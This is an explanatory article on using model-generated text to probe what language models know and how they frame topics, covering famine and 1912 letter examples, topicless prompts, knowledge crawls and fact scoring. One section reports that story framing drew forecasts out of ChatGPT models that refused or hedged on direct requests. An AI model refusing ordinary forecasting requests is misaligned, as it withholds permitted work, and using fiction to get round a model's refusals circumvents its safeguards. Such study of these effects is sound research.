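# Using model-generated text to probe what language models know and how they frame topics

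## What generated text can be evidence of

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. To find out what a model has learned, researchers often ask it to write something, such as an encyclopedia article about a battle, a story in which the other side won, or a letter in the style of 1912. They then read or score the result and infer something about the model. A study of this kind is a generation probe. It costs little to run, and it works even on commercial models whose training data and inner workings are kept private. But the same text can have many causes, and people use it to support claims of very different strength.

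### How a model produces text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To generate text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The picking step, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different texts.

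A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The model gives each possible token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that after "I fear the coming years will bring" a model at temperature 1 gives "war" 60%, "change" 30% and "ruin" 10%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. The order of the candidates stays the same. Once the model has written "war", every later token depends on it, so twenty mentions of war in one letter are closer to one observation than to twenty.

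Developers build a model in stages. They first train it only to predict text, on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and the result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, with the help of example answers and of ratings that say which answers are better. In an idealised version of the rating stage, which rewards well-rated answers and penalises drift away from the base model, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the final probability of an answer y to a prompt x as proportional to

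base(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y))

where r is the rating and β grows as the penalty weakens. Take two answers that the base model finds equally likely and whose ratings differ by 0.1. With β at 30, one ends up about twenty times as likely as the other. A mild preference among raters can become a near-fixed habit in the model, and a higher temperature will not bring the lost variety back, according to earlier work that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites.

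Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that the cutoff a developer reports may differ from the effective one. Instructing a model to answer as if the year were 1912 creates only a simulated cutoff, because the model retains what it learned from later text.

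### From filled blanks to whole pages

Generation probes grew out of a simpler test. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took facts stored as triples, like (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned each into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the gap correctly. Each model ranked the true word against a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 others. The best model they tested, Google's BERT-large, ranked the true word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata. It did so for 74.5% of facts involving one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", and 24.3% of those involving relations with many possible answers on both sides.

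Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on what a model knows, because rewording the sentence sometimes got a better result. They also warned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without any real understanding. They allowed only single-token answers and left longer ones as an open problem.

One correctly filled gap is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, because the model may answer differently when the sentence is reworded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to one sentence about the capital of Germany and "Hamburg" to a reworded one. The format also suits models that write from left to right badly, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that it can underestimate what they recall. In addition, the researcher picks the subject, the relation and the sentence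 in a gap test, and the model supplies one word. That word doesn't show which facts the model would have put in an article, which it would have left out, or whom the article would have blamed. To learn this, researchers have to let the model write freely, but free text mixes what a model has learned with how it habitually writes.

### Knowledge, assumptions and framing

Fierro and colleagues discuss five competing philosophical definitions of knowledge, several of which require more than a true answer. Under one, the model must also accept whatever follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower definition that is easier to apply in measurement. By this definition, a model knows a fact if, for every version of the question, more than half of its gradable answers are correct. The versions include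 a reversed question, such as one that gives Florence and asks for Dante.

An assumption is something a text takes for granted without stating it. A letter that debates which emperor will dominate Europe in 1950 assumes that Europe will still have emperors. Because no sentence in the letter states this, a scorer who checks only stated facts will miss it.

Most researchers who study framing start from the political scientist Robert Entman's definition. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or what should be done. His example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which presented civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support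 for the other side as the remedy. A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. The same facts can also be framed in different ways. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky about an epidemic expected to kill 600 people. In it, 72% of subjects chose a programme when told it would save 200 of them, and 22% chose the same programme when told that 400 would die.

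Researchers make three kinds of request. A historical request asks for an account of what happened, which they can check against the record. A counterfactual request asks how events would have gone if some fact had been different. Researchers have had OpenAI's GPT-3 write alternate histories of this kind, and Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026) follows a literary scholar who wants to know how fiction would have developed if a landmark novel had never existed. There is no record to check such a text against, so the useful evidence is what it changes and what it holds constant. A period-style request asks for text as if from a stated earlier date. The risk is anachronism, the import of modern "knowledge, assumptions, styles, or norms" (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, 2025). In that study, depending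 on the model, up to 20% of texts contained blatantly anachronistic disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

### Four claims that one text may have to carry

Suppose a generated text contains X, where X is a fact, a prediction or a slant. A researcher might conclude that the model can produce X, that it produces X by default, that it encodes X internally, or that X is typical of its training text. If the model produces X by default, then it can produce X, but every other inference from one of these conclusions to another needs evidence from outside the text.

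One text is enough to show that a model can produce X, as long as the prompt did not supply X. Failure is much harder to interpret. The literary scholar in the Data & Society account found that models asked for 1920s prose tended to avoid the open racism of the time, so a text without it may reflect safety training and reveal little about what the model learned about the decade. A poor imitation also doesn't show that a model has no sense of the period. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that models that reason before answering can typically identify their own period answers as weak.

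Dierking and colleagues tested whether models that fail to express a view can't express it or won't. They trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models increasingly failed to do so as training went on. The researchers also asked the models which of two answers expressed the requested view. In most cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it failed this test too, and in a smaller share it recognised the right answer but still gave the other. Some partly trained versions that no longer picked the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in their own words. A claim that a model cannot express a view therefore needs evidence from several forms of request and a recognition test.

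A claim about what a model does **by default** needs many samples from prompts that do not push toward that behavior. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five wordings of "write a story", running each wording 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% had a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias. At least one of eleven such recurring words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A reader who saw only one story could not have noticed this pattern.

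That a model **encodes** X is a claim about what its parameters store, and text is only indirect evidence for it. A correct statement may come from a guess or from reasoning over other facts, and a model may fail to state a fact that it stores. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably appeared in training, such as a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the answer. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Encoding may also depend on the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that facts a model learns on one task, such as completing a sentence, often fail to carry over to another, such as judging a statement true or false. Researchers should therefore test the claim in several formats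 and, where they have access, examine the model's probabilities and internal activations, which can reveal knowledge that the model encodes but does not write.

Inferring what is **typical of the training text** is the least safe of the four steps, though it looks the most natural. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes an LLM as "a model of the text it is trained on", which is a fair first approximation for a base model but can be very wrong for an assistant. Hamilton and Mimno counted "Elias" 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, against 2.7 in contemporary novels. They could also check the training data of OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, because it is public. The name appeared 4.0 times per million words in the fiction used for the first stage of training and 52.7 times in the stories used for post-training. Only 3,053 of those 78,958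 stories contained any of the eleven words.

Checking the claim therefore requires a count in the training text itself, which most developers do not release. The next best evidence is text from the base model. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one OLMo model continue published short stories at four stages of its training, and measured how unevenly each continuation moved from topic to topic. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's continuations were 8.0% less uneven than the human text, and those from the version after the first stage of post-training were 15.1% less uneven. Part of the 15.1% gap may come from the prompt, since the base model received only the story, while the later versions were also instructed to continue it. But the base model's own gap suggests that even its text does not simply mirror what people write.

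### A letter from 1912

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant model for a private letter, dated spring 1912, in which an educated European describes what lies ahead for the continent, and the letter predicts a great war. The prediction may come from the model's knowledge of 1914. This would be leakage, which is when later knowledge influences a text that should be free of it. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight, and Luo and colleagues warn that apparent foresight in such a model could be memorised hindsight.

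But people in 1912 did fear a war. 1914-1918-online's *The Way to War* lists two Moroccan crises, the Bosnian crisis, an arms race on land and sea, and threats of war in the Balkans in 1912–13, but maintains that none of this made war inevitable. People at the time were more uneasy than certain. In July 1913 the German chief of staff, Moltke, wrote, "Nobody knows what is to come of the situation" (quoted in *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy, 1914–1918*). A model could produce the prediction from text that was in print at the time.

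The remaining explanation is that the model may be imitating fiction. Novelists who set a scene in 1912 write for readers who know that war is coming, and they like to let a character sense it. The closest measurements cover other habits. Li and colleagues cite work which found that AI stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy plots. Foreshadowing would fit that pattern, though this is a guess. This explanation overlaps with hindsight, since the novelists wrote after 1914. Still, asking for a sober forecast instead of a letter might remove the foreshadowing, but only if it comes from fiction and not from hindsight.

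Details that nobody had in 1912, such as an archduke's murder in Sarajevo or a line of trenches from the Channel to Switzerland, prove that hindsight leaked into the letter. Their absence is only weak evidence against leakage, because the model's knowledge of the outcome can still affect how certain the letter sounds.

Comparing generated letters with real letters and newspapers from 1912 tests whether fears of the time explain the generated predictions of war. If 30 in 100 of the real documents predict a general war, and about 30 in 100 generated letters do so for the same reasons and with the same doubts, fears of the time are enough to explain the predictions. If 95 in 100 generated letters predict it, something else must be contributing. Generated letters can also be compared with the output of a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date. A forum thread, *On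 what data is it trained?*, quotes the makers of one such model, Ranke-4B, as saying that its 1913 version names Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions when asked about dangers to peace. Talkie, a model trained on text up to 1930, wrote of "smouldering animosities" in Europe but thought a second world war unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A reader who did not know its cutoff could easily have mistaken the first half of that answer for hindsight. Vintage models can also pick up information from after their cutoff. Luo and colleagues found that theirs, with a cutoff of 1913, had learned of the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 from later volumes of a long-running serial.

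To test whether a model foreshadows out of habit, a researcher can request the same letter from an invented kingdom that is at peace with its neighbours and has no arms race. Neither hindsight nor the fears of 1912 would give the letter's author a reason to expect war. If these letters hint at war as often as the European ones, habit alone could explain the hints. If 40 out of 100 do, compared with 95 out of 100 for Europe, the habit is real, but much of the European result is left for hindsight and period fears to explain.

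## Choosing what text to ask for

The 1912 letter combines a private genre, an educated writer, a date, and a subject that invites prediction. Each of these choices can change what the model writes, so a finding about the letter may be due to just one of them. It usually makes sense to start with the simplest request that could answer the question, and to add a genre, a narrator or a plot only when the question requires one.

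### Four kinds of request

The Great Famine in Ireland, which followed the arrival of potato blight in 1845, is a useful subject for comparing requests because historians have documented its main facts and people still argue about how much blame the British government deserves.

For testing knowledge, a plain description works best, such as a 400-word account of the famine for general readers, because it calls for facts that a scorer can check. It also shows which causes the model puts first when nobody has asked for an opinion. The drawback is that an even-handed paragraph about blight and relief policy may reflect a habit the assistant learned in post-training, and the same model might treat the famine quite differently in a speech. To address this, researchers who study framing score a free description in a separate second step or spread their requests over as many as eleven writing scenarios.

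Text in a set genre, such as an editorial, a sermon or a school textbook, follows that genre's conventions. An editorial has to take a side, so blame in a generated editorial is weak evidence that the model blames anyone by default. The evidence is much stronger if the editorial, the sermon and the textbook all blame the same people. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025) asked for the same frame in an original short story, a passage from the Bible and a story from science fiction. Those tasks differ in more than genre, though, because the model has to invent the short story, recall the Bible passage and summarise the science fiction.

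Fiction is good for finding a model's assumptions because stories can include details that nobody asked for, such as who owns the house, who speaks English and whether the landlord ever appears. It is a poor test of knowledge, because a false statement may come from a mistaken character and a missing fact may not fit the plot. GPT-4's stories also lack tension and are more positive than human ones, according to work by Tian and colleagues cited in *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024). A hopeful ending to a famine story may therefore reflect that tendency more than anything the model has learned about Ireland.

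A prompt with no topic will almost never produce a text about the famine, but it can show what the model tends to write when the request gives it little to go on.

### Prompts without a topic

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 openings that name no subject, six in each of six styles. They include "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and some are only punctuation. Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the fixed markup that marks where a user's message ends and an assistant model's reply should begin. Without the template, the model continues the text. With it, the model often responds to an opening like "Let's think step by step." with a short question about what the user would like to think through.

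Sixteen models generated 16,000 texts each, 256,000 in all, and GPT-OSS-120B labeled every text by subject. The models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Of the GPT-OSS texts, 27.1% were about programming and 24.6% about mathematics. These two subjects made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote the least technical text and the most literature (9.1%), followed by psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Religion was the subject of 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and fewer than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

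The labels are rough. When two other models relabelled a sample of about 33,000 texts, all three labellers agreed on only 63% of them. But each classified more than half of GPT-OSS's texts as programming or mathematics, so the main contrast holds despite the disagreement. The neutral-looking openings also affected the topics. Openings like "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology, while conversational and punctuation-only openings led mostly to mathematics and programming.

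Such preferences are very weak evidence of what a model knows. Fewer than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, the lowest share of the four families, yet Kwon and Zou note that its results on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse than the others'. The texts a model does write are slightly more informative. A labelling model rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert level, against 27.6% of Llama's. These ratings measure only difficulty, though, and a solution that looks difficult can be wrong.

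Kwon and Zou also suggest that the models may generate so much mathematics and programming because such material makes up a large share of their training data. That is plausible, but all 16 models had gone through post-training, which still affects their output when the chat template is removed. As with the name Elias in OLMo's stories, only a count in the training text could show which stage of training the tendency comes from.

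Without a template, models also get stuck in loops. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the text. By this definition, 6.8% of all texts were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the loops continued to the length limit. Loops mostly reflect the generation process, since each repetition makes the next one more likely.

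The looped phrase can still be a clue to what the model memorised. One DeepSeek loop contained a mathematics problem and its solution, with the speakers marked "human" and "gpt". It could be a memorised training example or an imitation of one, and we can't tell which from the text alone. Llama's loops included links to social media accounts. Many of the models' links were invalid, but one Llama text had links to real personal Facebook and Instagram pages. Unlike an endlessly repeated "let me know", a working address that nobody could guess is good evidence of memorisation.

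Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, kept the assistant setting and told models to write "about anything you want", in any format and style. Twenty models from ten providers wrote 20 essays each. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the 20 writers, labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative". The next most common label, "whimsical", was given to 19. The most common themes were memory (38 essays) and attention (28).

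So the models agreed much more on tone than on theme, since even memory accounts for less than a tenth of the essays. Some of the agreement on tone may come from the labeller, which could use any word and may have tended to repeat one. The request also affects how similar the models' responses are. When Wang and colleagues told the same models that they had some free time and gave them a terminal and web access, the models did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical images, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare with, so they could not tell which stage of training produced the contemplative tendency.

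The two studies seem to disagree, since model families differ sharply in one and models sound alike in the other. The chat template could explain part of the difference. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, with 50 samples from each. Most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while answers without it also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. A researcher who finds that a model's stories about the Irish famine are all quiet and reflective should therefore check what the model writes in the same setting without an assigned topic. If those texts are just as reflective, the tone has little to do with the famine.

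### Forecasts inside stories

Fiction can also elicit text that a model will not produce when asked directly. The best-known attempt, now mainly of historical interest, is *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* In spring 2023, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked ChatGPT about events of 2022, although its training data was supposed to end in September 2021. For the Academy Awards of March 2022, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants, using separate accounts, each ran both prompts 50 times, for 100 trials per prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 responses to each prompt named the real winner.

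| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor: Troy Kotsur | 1 | 2 | 25 | 100 |
| Actor: Will Smith | 17 | 80 | 19 | 97 |
| Supporting actress: Ariana DeBose | 34 | 73 | 35 | 99 |
| Actress: Jessica Chastain | 0 | 0 | 13 | 42 |
| Picture: *CODA* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The results for inflation were weaker. Both models refused every direct request. In the stories, a character looked back on the past year and recited the monthly figures. When the character was an unnamed economist lecturing to students, the answers were mostly wrong. When it was Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, the range of GPT-4's answers included the rate that consumers expected, as measured by the University of Michigan, in every month. Actual inflation was often at the edge of that range. The range was also so wide that it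 would include the true rate fairly often even if the model had little skill. For October 2021, the middle 90% of answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%.

Pham and Cunningham conclude that stories draw better predictions out of the model. They also raise the possibility that OpenAI had made its models reluctant to forecast and the stories got around this. Their results support this explanation. Asked directly about the best actor, GPT-3.5 gave several names in 55 trials, no name in 28, and Will Smith in the remaining 17. It was therefore right every time it gave a single name, compared with 80% of the time in stories. GPT-4 named a single actor in only 26 direct trials, and 19 of these (73%) were Smith, against 97% in stories. For best actress, it picked Chastain in 13 of about 60 direct trials with an answer, or 22%, against 42% in stories. Refusals and hedging therefore explain all of the gap in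 GPT-3.5's best-actor predictions and much of it in the other cases, but GPT-4 still did somewhat better in stories.

GPT-4 might have seen the results in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the vast majority of the pre-training data ends in September 2021, but a footnote adds that the training data contains "a small amount of more recent data". Pham and Cunningham tested for this with facts that nobody could have predicted in 2021: winning lottery numbers, the last four teams in the 2022 college basketball tournament, its champion, and the top-grossing films of early 2022. Both models failed on all of them with both kinds of prompt. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) use the same logic to test for later knowledge in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*.

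These failures are good evidence that the models had no live access to the web, but weaker evidence against a small leak. A few stray documents from 2022 are far more likely to mention the Oscars, where Will Smith slapped a presenter, than a lottery draw. The basketball champion is a fairer comparison because that result was also widely reported.

A rerun in May 2024 gives better evidence. By then GPT-4's training data reached December 2023, and its stories named *CODA* as best picture in all 100 trials, up from 18. This suggests that the 2023 version had not read much about the ceremony, or it should have done better than 18. When asked directly, though, the updated GPT-4 named *CODA* in only 2 of 100 trials, so testing with one kind of prompt can miss knowledge that a model has.

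The rerun also shows that a perfect score does not prove a leak. GPT-3.5 now had a reported cutoff of January 2022, two months before the ceremony, and it named Will Smith every time with both prompts. He had been a strong contender through 2021, so this may be a confident guess. Reported cutoffs are still hard to rely on. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a recent model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has pre-training data up to September 2025 but post-training data up to May 2026. One precaution is to ask the model whether it remembers the event and, if so, to give details that only memory could supply, as the prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) does.

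The remaining possible explanation is luck. The 100 trials measure how consistently a model gives an answer, not how accurate it is. GPT-3.5's stories gave the supporting actor award to J. K. Simmons 83 times, and he lost. Accuracy can be judged on only five awards from one evening. GPT-4's most frequent story answer was right for all four acting awards. Someone choosing at random among five nominees would manage that once in 625 attempts, so blind luck is unlikely, but someone who backed four favourites, each with a 60% chance, would manage it about once in eight. The prompt behind the perfect score also has a flaw. It lists Kotsur first among the supporting actors, ahead of four names in alphabetical order. Wang and colleagues found that several models, when given two options, strongly favour the one in a particular position, whether first or second. GPT-3.5 was given the same list and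 almost never chose Kotsur, so order can't fully explain GPT-4's answer, but shuffling the names would have removed the doubt.

Later tests with many more questions have not found the advantage. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after their cutoffs, along with news summaries from before each outcome. Lu compared the models' direct forecasts with those they gave in scripts where two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the event on the day it is decided. Both were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 directly and 0.199 with the script. On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models scored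 worse with the script.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompts with a plain control on 100 questions. Simulated dialogues, simulated debates and hypothetical scenarios made no significant difference. Neither study repeats the original exactly, and neither tests the 2023 models. But the four models Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested refused or failed to answer only 0.8% to 4.3% of the time, while GPT-4 in 2023 had given no pick in 40% to 48% of direct trials for three of the acting awards. A story therefore had few refusals to overcome, which fits the view that overcoming refusals accounted for most of the original effect. A story is reasonable to try when a model declines a request, but it is not a general way to get better knowledge out of a model.

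### Changing one thing at a time

The clearest way to learn how a feature of a request affects the output is to compare two prompts that differ only in that feature. Writing such a pair is harder than it sounds. Pham and Cunningham attribute the better figures in Powell's speech to the choice of speaker, but their two prompts also differ in other ways. The economist talks to students about the link between inflation and unemployment and gives figures up to June 2022. Powell speaks in October 2022, covers monetary policy and gives figures up to August. Any of these differences could have changed the figures.

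In their best pair, they added two sentences to the Powell prompt about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the embargo on Russian oil and gas. GPT-4's inflation figures fell and became less accurate, although an oil embargo would normally push prices up. Because nothing else had changed, the added sentences are very likely the cause. Schoenegger and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale. They started from one control prompt, changed one thing at a time, and compared scores on the same question and model.

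Pairs can also expose things that a model never states. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) compares economic forecasts that models make under a real date and a fake one. With statistics from May 2021, every model predicted higher growth under the real date, yet the explanations almost never mentioned later events. Some pairs are useful even when nobody can check the answers. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* had three models write reports of economic results for 2025 under a Harris or a Trump administration, with 500 trials per model and measure. All three gave better results under Harris. The comparison shows what the models assumed, but it cannot show that they were right, because only one of those administrations came to exist.

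For the Irish famine, a pair that changes only the genre could look like this:

> Write an encyclopedia entry of about 400 words on the Great Famine in Ireland, 1845–1852, for adult readers.

> Write a short story of about 400 words on the Great Famine in Ireland, 1845–1852, for adult readers.

The subject, dates, length and readers stay the same in both genres. Before generating anything, the researcher should decide what to count, choosing something that both genres can contain. Two suitable questions are whether the text mentions that food was exported from Ireland during the famine, and whether it describes the British government as partly responsible for the deaths. The researcher should generate each text in a new session so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. A scorer who reads the full texts will see which ones are stories, so it helps to have someone else extract the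 relevant statements and pass on only those.

With n texts per prompt, and shares p₁ and p₂ that contain the item, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

When comparing two sets of 100 texts, if about half of each set has the feature being counted, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap below roughly 14 points could easily be chance. Rewording each prompt without changing its meaning shows how much the result depends on wording alone.

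Suppose 70 of the entries mention food exports but only 25 of the stories do. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the model can supply the fact but tends to leave it out of fiction. A researcher who asked only for stories might conclude that the model could not supply it.

Suppose the government gets blamed in 40 entries and 70 stories. The difference could be specific to Ireland, or stories in general could need a villain. Running the same pair on the Finnish famine of 1866–1868 would help to separate the two explanations. If the share that blames the government is also about 30 points higher in the Finnish stories, the genre is probably responsible. If it is only 5 points higher, something about the Irish case matters, but that may be the actual history or the way novelists have written about it rather than a bias that the model adds.

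## Measuring what a model knows from the articles it writes

A researcher can count how many famine entries mention food exports only after thinking of food exports. Every fixed set of questions has this limit, including Petroni and colleagues' gap test, which drew its facts from existing collections. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call the problem availability bias, a term psychologists use for judging by what comes to mind most easily. They obtained 84,000 statements about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They could not find either kind of fact in Wikidata, so a test built from Wikidata would have missed them.

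In recursive generation, the researcher names one subject and has the model write about it. Software picks out the names in the answer, asks the model about each one, and repeats this with the new answers. Because the researcher chooses only the starting point, this method can reach subjects that nobody would have put in a test.

### From one name to a hundred million facts

In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) extracted facts from GPT-3. They gave the model a subject, such as Alan Turing, and had it list the kinds of fact that apply, like place of birth or education, and then fill in each one. They asked in several wordings and kept an answer only if at least two wordings produced it. Their prompt also included examples with the answer "Don't know", taken from questions the model had got wrong. With these precautions, 83.3% of the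 facts about 100 test subjects were correct, compared with 54.6% without them. For crawls that went one link further, the figures were 82.0% and 43.4%.

Cohen and colleagues could not calculate what share of all the true facts about Turing the model had recalled, because nobody has a complete list, so they reported the number of correct facts instead. Later crawls also lack a complete list to measure against.

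Hu and colleagues took the idea much further with GPTKB. They started from Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined a web of linked documents, and followed names for ten rounds. The crawl reached MIT after one link, Turing after two and Kyoto after three. GPT-4o-mini produced 101 million claims about 2.9 million subjects in 27 hours, for $3,500. Hu and colleagues compared 1,000 of the claims with web search results and rated 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false.

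For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the crawl with the stronger GPT-4.1 and got 100 million facts about 6.1 million subjects. They rated 75.5% of a sample true and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 facts found 75% correct and 14% wrong. The latest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), is smaller, with 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million subjects, and tries to distinguish between things that share a name.

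The size of a crawl is a poor measure of how much a model knows. The GPTKB prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 subjects had 10 facts and 66,000 had 50, so the totals partly reflect the numbers in the prompt. Some crawls also never finish. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, limited crawls to the ancient city of Babylon. GPT-4.1-mini completed all ten of its runs, with about 1,670 names in each. Llama 4 Scout was still running after 96 hours and had 440,000 names, many of them invented or off topic, such as the central bank of Iraq, founded in 1947.

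Statistics from a crawl need similar care. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, asked ChatGPT whether it knew more men or more women, and it answered men. They marked this as false because GPTKB v1.5 has 1.16 women for every man. But the crawl states a gender for only about 22% of its people. In the first GPTKB, 15,000 gender entries were female and 8,000 male, although more of the first names were male (47%) than female (37%). The ratio may reflect whose gender GPT-4.1 tends to mention rather than how many men and women it knows, so ChatGPT's answer could still be right.

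### How LLMpedia writes an article

Lists of triples are very different from what people read, so Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write whole encyclopedia articles from memory, without a search engine. They again used Vannevar Bush as the starting topic.

For each subject, the model first outlines six or seven headings suited to it. The outline for Bush included his early life, his wartime work and his influence. The model then writes the article under those headings and links the names that deserve their own articles. The prompt asks for about 716 words, the average length of a Wikipedia article, and for 50 to 100 different links if the subject is famous or 15 to 30 if it is not.

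The links then go through three filters:

1. Software removes differences in spelling and punctuation, so that "U.S." and "US" count as one name, and drops names that already have an article.
2. The model rejects generic terms such as "engineer" and keeps specific ones such as "Office of Scientific Research and Development".
3. Software looks for different names with very similar meanings, such as "Deutschland" and "Germany", and the model decides whether they refer to the same thing.

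Links that pass the filters join the queue of subjects to write about. GPT-5-mini's articles contained 70.2 million links, of which about 1.06 million became new subjects. The filters can't distinguish two places that are both written as just "Dresden", so the second never gets an article.

GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek-V3 model wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller runs on chosen topics brought the total to roughly 1.3 million. In some of these smaller runs, Saeed and Razniewski gave the models political personas, which bears more on framing than on knowledge.

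### Checking one claim at a time

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a chosen source supports. Scoring whole sentences would hide errors, because a sentence such as "Bush was born in Massachusetts and founded MIT" is half right. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. These assumptions suit biographies better than contested history. For example, in an article on the Irish famine, the score would give a minister's year of birth the same weight as the death toll.

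Looking up whether an opinion is true also makes little sense, so *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines these as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. This would exclude "The government was heartless" from scoring but keep "the government closed its soup kitchens in 1847".

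A model can also get a perfect FActScore by writing very little. VeriScore addresses this by combining precision P, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with a measure of quantity R:

R = min(1, S / K)

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

S is the number of supported claims, and K is the expected number. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that K is the median number of supported claims across all the tested models' answers in the same domain. If K is 10, an answer with four claims, all supported, has a P of 100%, an R of 40% and an F₁ of 57%. This score rewards a model for supplying as many facts as other models do, but doesn't measure how much of its own knowledge the model used.

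Saeed and Razniewski follow the same basic procedure. Their model judge, GPT-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten claims from an article. Software then searches for evidence using only the subject's name, either in the Wikipedia article or on up to three pages from vetted sites such as other encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. If the search used the claims themselves, it could favour pages that repeat the article's mistakes. But a search by name can miss a fact about Bush that appears only on a page about one of his colleagues.

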